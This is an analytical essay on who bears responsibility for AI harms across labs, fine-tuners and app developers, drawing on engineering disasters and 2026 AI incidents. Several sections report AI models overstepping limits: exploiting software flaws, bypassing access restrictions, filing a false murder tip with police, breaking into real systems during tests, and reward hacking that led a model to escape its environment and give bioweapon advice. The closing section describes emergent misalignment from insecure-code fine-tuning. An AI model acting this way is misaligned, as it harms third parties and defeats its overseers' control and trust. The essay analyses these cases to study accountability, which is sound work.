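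In other cases the doctor had no real part in the decision. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man in Montana caught polio after taking a vaccine at a mass clinic. The risk was roughly one in a million, but nobody had considered whether it was worth taking for him. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to ensure that a warning reached him. A Massachusetts court reasoned similarly about contraceptive pills in 1985, since women often chose the pill themselves and saw a doctor only about once a year. New Jersey's highest court went further in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999) and refused the defence to a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women. Few other courts have followed it on advertising.

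A laboratory that sends an app developer a long document about a model's weaknesses might want to use the same defence. Under the Canadian test, it could do so only if the developer then understood those weaknesses almost as well as the laboratory did. Reed and colleagues observe that downstream firms often don't know a model's failure modes, which suggests that many developers would not understand them well enough. When a laboratory offers its own chatbot to the public, there is no intermediary between it and the users.

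The doctrine also depends on the intermediary wanting to protect the person at risk. A doctor who learns that a drug can damage the liver has good reason to protect her patient from that harm. If a laboratory warns its customers that a model can help to make a virus, most will take care, but a customer who wants to make one will learn from the warning that the model can help. The people the virus would harm have no doctor to act on the warning for them. For misuse on that scale, a warning can't replace safeguards in the model or control over who gets access to it.

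### The paramount rule

In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members that their first professional obligation was to protect the interests of their client or employer. Today the codes of most American engineering societies require engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public, and loyalty to an employer is a secondary duty. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Theories of whistleblowing address what more she must do if they ignore her.

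The profession has also rejected the idea that each engineer is responsible only for their own part. In 1981, two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) recounts that the primary engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he wasn't managing, and assumed that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that every engineer was responsible for his own work, but the American Society of Civil Engineers held that whoever puts his seal on the final design is responsible for every structural element in it.

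The engineer with the seal must make sure that somebody competent has done every calculation, but he doesn't have to redo them himself. This makes his job much more manageable. It also prevents a change from going unchecked because two people each think the other is checking it.

### Challenger

The best-known test of the paramount rule came on the evening of 27 January 1986. NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, after a night below freezing. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, sealed the joints between their segments with rubber rings. Its engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to hold back the burning gas. On a conference call, Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight.

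NASA's managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's representatives left the call to confer, and the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson again argued for a delay. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, said the company had to make a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Four executives, including Lund, decided in favour of launching, and the engineers had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

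Mason was requesting a role exemption. Lund knew the same things about the seals whether he acted as an engineer or as a manager. Changing roles only gave him permission to weigh them differently, giving more weight to the customer's wishes and the schedule. Applbaum's complaint about professionals who redescribe a deception as advocacy fits this case well, since calling the launch a management decision made it no safer.

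Managers have to weigh some things that engineers don't. Every shuttle launch carried some risk, and someone had to decide how much was acceptable. The engineers' evidence was also incomplete. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight, but it had also leaked on a warm one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that those involved mostly followed their organisations' normal procedures, and that years of flights with minor seal damage had taught them to regard the damage as acceptable. On her account, telling people to be braver would not have fixed much.

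But the incomplete evidence should have counted against launching, because a contractor that can't show its rockets will work in the cold has a good reason to wait for a warmer day. Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally Thiokol had to prove it was safe. This reversal of the burden of proof did as much damage as the switch from engineering to management judgment.

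The commission found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended against the launch, or that its engineers still opposed it. Managers below them regarded the question as settled. Boisjoly and his colleagues had done their duty by objecting, but their objection had no effect in the approval process once their own executives overruled it. An AI laboratory that encourages its researchers to raise concerns could repeat this mistake if the executive who approves a release sees only a summary from the team that wants to release it.

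### The 737 MAX

At Thiokol, managers overruled the people doing the checking. Many of the people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX for the regulator worked for Boeing.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading led MCAS to push a Lion Air jet's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

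The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but Congress allows it to delegate much of the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. They stay on the manufacturer's payroll while acting on the FAA's behalf. This is sensible in some ways, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any government inspector could, and the FAA would have needed an enormous staff to do everything itself.

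But delegation required Boeing employees to represent the FAA while working for the company. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a 2020 report by a US House committee. The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. At least four of the delegated employees knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

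Early safety documents described a version of MCAS that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds, but the key FAA officials didn't have full information about the new version. An international panel of regulators concluded that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training.

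Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in a 2020 law. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. They may speak to the agency directly, and a supervisor who interferes with them can face penalties. An AI laboratory's safety testers are in a similar position, except that no one outside the company has to appoint them. The history of MCAS also suggests that any approval should lapse when the product changes substantially. For example, a test of the general-purpose model provides little evidence about the version that the second firm has trained further on biology.

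### The nuclear operator

Nuclear safety rules start by giving one organisation prime responsibility for safety, a principle that would have made Boeing's position clearer. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) assigns this responsibility to the organisation responsible for the facility, usually the licence holder, and doesn't allow that organisation to delegate it. A power station's operator may hire a contractor to inspect its pipes, but the operator remains responsible for safety if the inspection is bad.

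The operator has the prime responsibility for safety, but others share in it. The same document gives designers, manufacturers and contractors their own responsibilities, and it requires an independent regulator, whose approval doesn't relieve the operator of its responsibility. The operator must also keep enough expertise in-house to judge what its suppliers deliver, which people in the industry call being an "intelligent customer".

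Making one party responsible for safety does not guarantee that it acts. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike its Fukushima plant. The company clearly had prime responsibility for safety, but it put off building defences and nobody forced it to act. In 2011 a wave of about that height flooded the reactors' power supplies. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

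The operator of an AI system is also hard to identify. The word suggests the deployer, such as the research company that uses the ordering agent, but that company has only a subscription, without the detailed design documents and hundreds of specialists that a nuclear operator has. For dangers that come from the model itself, a laboratory that runs the model on its own computers is more like the operator, because it can monitor the model and switch it off. Once a laboratory publishes a model for anyone to download, no single party can do this.

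### Is AI work a profession?

Unlike pharmacists and many civil engineers, AI developers have no licence to lose. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that this is one of four reasons not to expect medical ethics to work for them. At the time, at least 84 public and private bodies had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the classic principles of medicine: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

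Mittelstadt first argues that medicine has a shared aim, the patient's health, and duties that put the patient first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main legal duties are to shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Second, doctors have worked out what good conduct is over a long history, often after terrible failures, as when the Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi medical experiments. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of their decisions.

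His third point is that hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed codes for turning a principle into a decision about a patient, while a developer who wants to make a system "fair" has little guidance in choosing among the word's conflicting meanings. His final point is that AI work lacks enforceable accountability. A doctor can lose her licence, but a programmer expelled from a computing society can keep working. Mittelstadt cites one study in which a leading code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a review of many studies in which codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

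Structural engineering weakens the argument that AI developers lack medicine's shared aims, because structural engineers don't have patients either. They work for clients who want cheap buildings, and the people who will use those buildings have no contract with them. Engineers still adopted the rule that public safety is paramount, so a profession can decide whose interests come first even when those interests conflict. AI's lack of a professional history is more worrying. Engineering codes and licences developed partly in response to collapsed bridges, and a field that might cause a catastrophe can't safely learn the same way.

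Some of this has changed since 2019. Barrett and colleagues' risk-management profile for general-purpose models is far more specific than the principles Mittelstadt criticised, and the EU's AI Act now puts enforceable duties on companies that supply such models. But individual researchers are still not licensed or subject to a tribunal of their peers.

That doesn't mean she has no duty. McDonald didn't need a professional code to see that he shouldn't approve a launch he thought might kill the crew. A profession supports that judgment with a standard to cite when a manager disagrees, colleagues who would say the same, and a penalty that makes the manager reconsider.

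*Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on interview studies to argue that many developers regard themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but have no strong community to which they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny. The article connects this with the excuses that the problem of many hands makes available. Its lead author, Tricia Griffin, interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctoral thesis. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that developers who get a request they think is wrong can resign, go public and probably lose their careers, or claim that the request is technically impossible. Claiming impossibility may stop one bad project, but it hides the real objection from everyone who could have learned from it.

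Griffin would leave legal responsibility with companies and their leaders but expect developers to account for their own choices. People who agree to an interview about ethics may be more thoughtful than their colleagues, so her interviews can't show how common ethical concerns are among developers. The interviews suggest that some developers would use better support if they had it.

### Licences

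Sharma would provide that support by making AI engineering a licensed profession. People who build commercial AI products would need a licence, which they could lose for ignoring mandatory technical and ethical standards. They could be sued for malpractice, even by people who had never dealt with them, and a contract with the customer couldn't remove that liability. Following the Hyatt case, whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests.

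The most attractive part of the proposal is that it would limit what employers can demand. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make her treat them negligently. Similarly, Sharma suggests, Meta couldn't make its engineers take part in the open release of a highly capable model if their profession prohibited such releases. An engineer could refuse by citing the rule, without having to persuade her employer that her moral objection was justified.

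The pharmacy cases are a reason for caution, since the pharmacists were licensed and their employers allegedly still rushed them into neglecting their duty. American licensing laws also generally exempt engineers who work inside manufacturing companies, so the engineers who design rockets and airliners often don't need a licence. Sharma's plan has a similar gap. It covers products for the public but leaves out research laboratories, by analogy with physicians who study new treatments without practising medicine. A frontier researcher who invents a more powerful training method might therefore need no licence, although her work could affect catastrophic risk more than the work of a hundred licensed app developers.

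Another difficulty is that courts judge professionals largely by the accepted practice of their field. Sharma values this standard because it protects careful engineers from uninformed juries, but if every leading laboratory tests its models for two weeks, two weeks may become accepted practice whether or not it is enough. Sharma acknowledges that medical boards have been underfunded and too lenient, and that professions use licences to keep out competitors, so she proposes boards with many lay members and enforcement by a separate government agency. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, doubted that licensing was feasible at the time. Mittelstadt suggests starting with the developers of high-risk systems and of systems for public bodies, such as facial recognition for the police. He also wants to shift attention from individual developers to the businesses that employ them.

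### Duties of loyalty to users

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI companies can have fiduciary duties even before a profession forms. A fiduciary is someone who must use their discretion for another person's benefit, as a trustee does. Some people become fiduciaries by taking up a recognised office, and others through the way a relationship actually develops. Lange argues that a company running an AI assistant can belong to the second group because it controls how the assistant behaves, users can't inspect or influence that control, and the company has designed the assistant to present itself as acting for them. If users reasonably come to rely on this over weeks or months, the company has in effect undertaken to look after their interests, regardless of its terms of service.

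Lange derives four duties from this:

- Loyalty forbids the company to put its interest in keeping users engaged ahead of their welfare.
- Care requires competent and informed decisions.
- Candour requires it to tell users what they need to know, including when the assistant changes materially.
- Good faith limits the purposes for which it may change an assistant that people already rely on.

Each duty falls on whoever controls the activity it covers. A laboratory that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and an app developer that monitors the conversations owes care in monitoring them. This division still works when two firms share a role.

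The duty of care is the most useful of the four for safety. A user who becomes delusional over months of conversation may not notice, but the company could see the pattern in its records. Lange argues that a company that could find out and doesn't is already in breach, even if the harm couldn't have been prevented. The company also may not design its system so that it can't see the harm, unless its real reason is something like privacy. The same reasoning would count against the engineer at the fine-tuning firm if she avoided running a test because she suspected what it would show.

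Whether the legal concept of a fiduciary can extend this far is debatable. A trustee doesn't usually earn more when a beneficiary spends longer talking to her, as an AI company might. Lange concedes that commercial interests and an assistant's training are hard to separate, and concludes that a company must stop the conflicted activity if it can't prevent the conflict from shaping its decisions. Critics of similar proposals for online platforms worry that the fiduciary label could displace stronger regulation. Lange presents his account as a complement to regulation, and leaves open whether it applies to models that people download and run themselves.

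The main limit of Lange's theory for catastrophic risk is that its duties are owed to users. The theory allows a company to change an assistant to protect third parties, but it doesn't make the company their fiduciary. Someone who catches a virus that the ordering agent helped to create may never have used an AI system. The engineers' paramount rule covers that person because it protects the public, whoever the customer was.

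## What do frontier researchers and their laboratories owe?

If someone catches a virus that the ordering agent helped to make, there is a strong case that the laboratory that trained the agent's model owes her more than anyone else in the chain does. This is so even though the laboratory didn't build the agent or place the order, and she has probably never heard of it.

### The case for heavier duties upstream

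A laboratory decides what its model will be able to do. It chooses the training data, including whether to include detailed virology, and how much effort to spend teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. These choices carry over to every product built on the model. The laboratory also holds the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. While the weights stay on its own computers and customers pay only for access, the laboratory can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

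A safeguard in the model also protects every product at once. Suppose 500 firms sell products built on a model that can help make a virus, and each firm independently has a 99% chance of blocking that help. The chance that all 500 succeed is 0.99^500, or less than 1%, and someone who wants the virus needs only one to fail. Real firms often use the same filters, so their failures would overlap and the chance that all succeed would be higher. But a careful app developer can do nothing about a careless developer's product, while the laboratory can build safeguards into the model that cover both.

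The laboratory also sees the test results first, and for a while nobody else can see them. In July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so there was no downstream party to test it. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that when the people who deploy a system can't assess it, those with the information have a duty to be honest and forthcoming. Laboratories could do this better. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, though most companies scored in both years also did worse. Companies usually published their risk tests, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately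 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Finally, some of a laboratory's decisions are irreversible. A research company can switch off the ordering agent if it regrets using it, but a laboratory can't take back weights it has published. Anyone with a copy can train away the refusals and run the model where nobody is watching. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Publishing also lets outside researchers study the model and makes small firms less dependent on a few suppliers, and for most models these benefits may well outweigh the risk. But the laboratory has to judge the risk before it publishes, based on what a malicious fine-tuner could turn the model into. OpenAI tried this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, by training them to be as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity and then testing the result.

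The main objection is that laboratories don't know how others will use their models. The laboratory in the example never tested a version with extra training in biology and a means of payment, because no such version existed. This is a good reason to give other parties duties too, but it doesn't reduce the laboratory's duties much, because the most dangerous abilities, such as expert knowledge of viruses, are mostly visible in the model before anyone builds on it.

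### The duties and the laws behind them

Five duties follow from this case. A laboratory should test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and before its own staff use them widely. It should protect the weights from theft, including by its own staff. It should build in safeguards, tell downstream parties what the model can and can't safely do, and report incidents so that others can avoid similar ones. California, New York and the EU have turned versions of these duties into law.

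| Duty | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Publish a method for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| Protect the weights | Publish security practices and follow them | Provide adequate security |
| Build safeguards | Publish how the company will reduce catastrophic risks, and do so | Reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models |
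| Inform downstream parties | Publish the model's intended uses and restrictions | Give firms that build on the model documents on its abilities and limits |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Without undue delay, which the code puts at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Status in December 2026 | California: in force since January 2026. New York: takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |

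California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act doesn't prescribe specific tests or forbid any release, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. Publication still helps because outsiders can compare the frameworks and a company can't quietly ignore its own.

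New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's, though New York's has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The EU's AI Act is stricter, requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies require. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release and, in most cases, to let independent evaluators test the model. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the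 Act still binds both. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

No American law yet requires a laboratory to let outsiders check its safety work, but in September 2026 the largest companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

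Companies can change their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a rigid rule written years ago would be a bad guide now. But a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest motive to rewrite it. SB 53 wouldn't prevent this, since it lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

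### When one company held every role

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes mistakes that only Anthropic could have caught, whereas most discussions of the supply chain assume that several parties could catch a mistake. Its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, used link shorteners to evade limits in their own tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies.

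In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the instructions, which barred the model from logging in or opening an account, giving out personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but did not bar it from submitting forms altogether.

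Claude sent the fake murder tip to police on 18 July, and the police system treated it as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody noticed until Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked.

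If a customer had been running the same task through another company's product, the app developer might have blocked form submissions, the deployer might have reviewed a sample of the agent's actions each day, and the user might have seen the message before it was sent. In this case, Anthropic had trained and deployed the model, built the test and written the instructions. The only outsider was the police department, which did not know it was part of a test. A company that takes on every role needs different people to perform each role's duties, because whoever forgot to rule out form submissions is unlikely to notice the omission later.

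The incident would probably not have triggered a report under SB 53, which covers "critical safety incidents" such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. The federal government's new AI task force asked for more on the day of Anthropic's report, when it told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face consequences. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force didn't specify the consequences and that the law on liability remains unsettled. Reporting harmless incidents is worthwhile because the next agent that fills in a form without permission may request something more harmful than a police investigation.

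Adding a second party doesn't always make testing safer. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in an outside partner's test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access when in fact they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and the partner. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. The company now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and to monitor each run as it happens.

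In another case, an outside tester did catch the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August. Its tests also caused the harm, so the case is a poor example of prevention, but the public learned of the problem from someone other than the company that made the model.

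### How well can a laboratory judge itself?

Anthropic disclosed all this voluntarily, and few companies in any industry publish so much about their own failures. But it was slow to find some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a fourth break-in from January. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for an upcoming outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The company then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

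The company's first explanation also put too little blame on the model and made the problem sound much easier to fix. According to Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz summarises, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this. By the end of August it was describing them as failures of both alignment and security, because the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

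Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 risk report is its most thorough self-assessment. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter that it had not noticed earlier. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the unpublished version also led them to think that Anthropic's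 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is more worrying than a disagreement about only the level of risk would be. If a model is safe because it is weak, a more capable successor will lose that protection, and the same methods may again indicate a low risk. METR had made a similar criticism earlier, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the February edition's conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

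METR's independence also has limits. Its October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. As a result, readers could check METR's reasoning less well in November than in October. A regulator with a right to see the evidence and a duty to keep it secret would avoid some of these problems, because its access wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. Even with these limits, METR could say publicly that it found the company's case inadequate, which a laboratory assessing itself has little reason to do.

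### What the researcher owes

All the legal duties in the table fall on the company. A researcher doesn't decide when to release a model, and it would be unreasonable to blame her for a missing report to the AI Office. Her own duties concern what she can do and what she sees. She should run her tests as though she wanted to find a problem, record results that embarrass her team, and refuse to put her name to a conclusion she thinks false. Dent observes that researchers inevitably make choices about their models, and that those choices may never come to light unless researchers raise them with others.

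A model learns partly by practising tasks for a reward, and some tasks are flawed in ways that let the model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was making new tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use.

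The company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks to test their effects. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the publicly available models the company tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. A few missed warnings would let through far fewer than 80 flawed tasks, but the experiment shows why reviewers should read warnings before clearing them.

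The employer owes the reviewer enough time to do the review, just as Walgreens owed its pharmacists enough staff. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the process, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Only the company could order a freeze, but a reviewer with too many warnings to read could have told someone she was guessing.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

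It is harder to say whether a researcher should work at a frontier laboratory at all. Many people who worry about AI take jobs at these laboratories anyway, because they think the laboratory would otherwise hire someone else and build the same model. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), using the case of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but he thinks that since somebody will, refusing would only cost him a salary.

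Glover took the argument seriously because he judged acts largely by their consequences, and if refusing changes nothing, it is hard for someone with that view to say what is wrong with accepting. But he thought people overuse the argument, because they forget side effects, such as the influence of a refusal on colleagues, and treat a small difference as no difference. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of 100 beans. Next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, yet the villagers all go hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even when that share is spread across many victims.

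The bandits show that small contributions count, but the replaceable scientist has a better excuse than they do, because if he stays at home, another scientist does his entire share. Christopher Kutz offers one answer in *Complicity* (2000), using the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz argues that the crews were nonetheless accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally took part. On this view, being replaceable doesn't excuse a person from responsibility for a joint project.

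Complicity applies less clearly to an AI laboratory than to a bombing raid. The crews intended to destroy the city, whereas a laboratory intends to sell a useful product, and perhaps to cure diseases, but risks catastrophe in doing so. A researcher is complicit in wrongdoing only if taking that risk is wrong. She may have nothing to be complicit in if the laboratory tests carefully and would delay a dangerous release. But if it has repeatedly released models over its safety team's objections, it doesn't excuse her that someone else wanted her job.

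The claim that she is replaceable may also be false. Laboratories have reportedly offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars, which would make little sense if the next candidate were just as good. Suppose she would do ten units of work in a year and the next candidate would do nine. If the number of jobs is fixed, she adds one unit to the laboratory's output by joining. But if good researchers are scarce, a rival laboratory will probably create a post for the candidate she displaced. The field then gains nearly ten units more than if she had gone into medicine. How replaceable she is therefore depends on whether jobs or good applicants are scarce, and at the level of the best researchers, applicants are plainly scarcer.

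AI may change that calculation. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of the AI development tasks at Anthropic. As models take over more of the research, an additional researcher's labor will matter less, and their ability to understand the results and willingness to object will matter more.

People who join a laboratory to make it safer assume that they would do something the next candidate wouldn't. This can be true, since not every skilled researcher is worried about safety. But suppose a researcher takes a capability job and says that someone else would speed up the technology if she didn't, and that nobody else would speak up at meetings as she does. She should be suspicious of these beliefs, because both help her justify taking the job. Her argument would be more convincing if she joined the safety team, where she could do most of the good she claims with less of the harm.

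Companies make a similar argument. Amodei's reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, defends what he calls a "race to the top", in which a frontier company raises the standard for its competitors by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He lists costly steps Anthropic has taken, including supporting SB 53 and adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse. If he is right, a world without Anthropic would have the same technology a little later and with worse safeguards. But a company that must stay at the frontier to have influence must also keep pace with its rivals, and this will push them to go faster too. Whether the safeguards spread faster than this pressure is an empirical question, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in concluding that they do.

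A researcher deciding whether to leave has better evidence than one deciding whether to join, because she has seen how the laboratory behaves. Her departure also disrupts the laboratory's work more than her refusal to join would have, at least for a while, since her replacement has to learn what she knows. But by leaving she loses her access to the results and her say in what happens to them. It would help her to write down which decisions went differently because she was there. If she can't think of any after two years, she should give little weight to the worry that a less careful person would take her place.

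## What do fine-tuners and app developers owe?

Fine-tuners can damage the safeguards that a laboratory builds into its model, and app developers can make any failure of those safeguards more dangerous. Both usually make their changes after the laboratory has finished testing.

### What each can change

A fine-tuner shows the model thousands of examples, such as the second firm's biological data, and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which common, harmless training data had this effect.

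An app developer chooses the model and writes the instructions it receives before every request. The developer also decides which tools the model can use and what it may do with them without approval.

An app developer's additions can make a model more capable as well as better connected. Williams and colleagues report estimates for techniques such as teaching a model to use a search engine or having it choose among several of its own answers. By these estimates, most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. A laboratory that tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate what the finished agent can do, and the app developer is the first party that can test the complete agent.

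The app developer has the most control over the agent's permissions. Suppose the third firm doesn't want its agent to buy certain toxins. It could say so in the standing instructions, and the agent would probably obey most of the time. It could also make the payment system reject any order for a listed toxin unless a named person at the research company has approved it. That block works even if the model misreads its instructions or a user talks it into ignoring them. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip even though its instructions barred destructive submissions. The firm should still write the instructions, because no list will include every toxin.

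### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow task badly could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each example answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and that the model didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version published in Nature.

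The researchers then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The misaligned answers included suggestions that AI should enslave humans, as well as violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and found it in other models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same tasks didn't become broadly misaligned. In the original tests, neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause broad misalignment; the training examples also had to show it being given to people who expected something safe.

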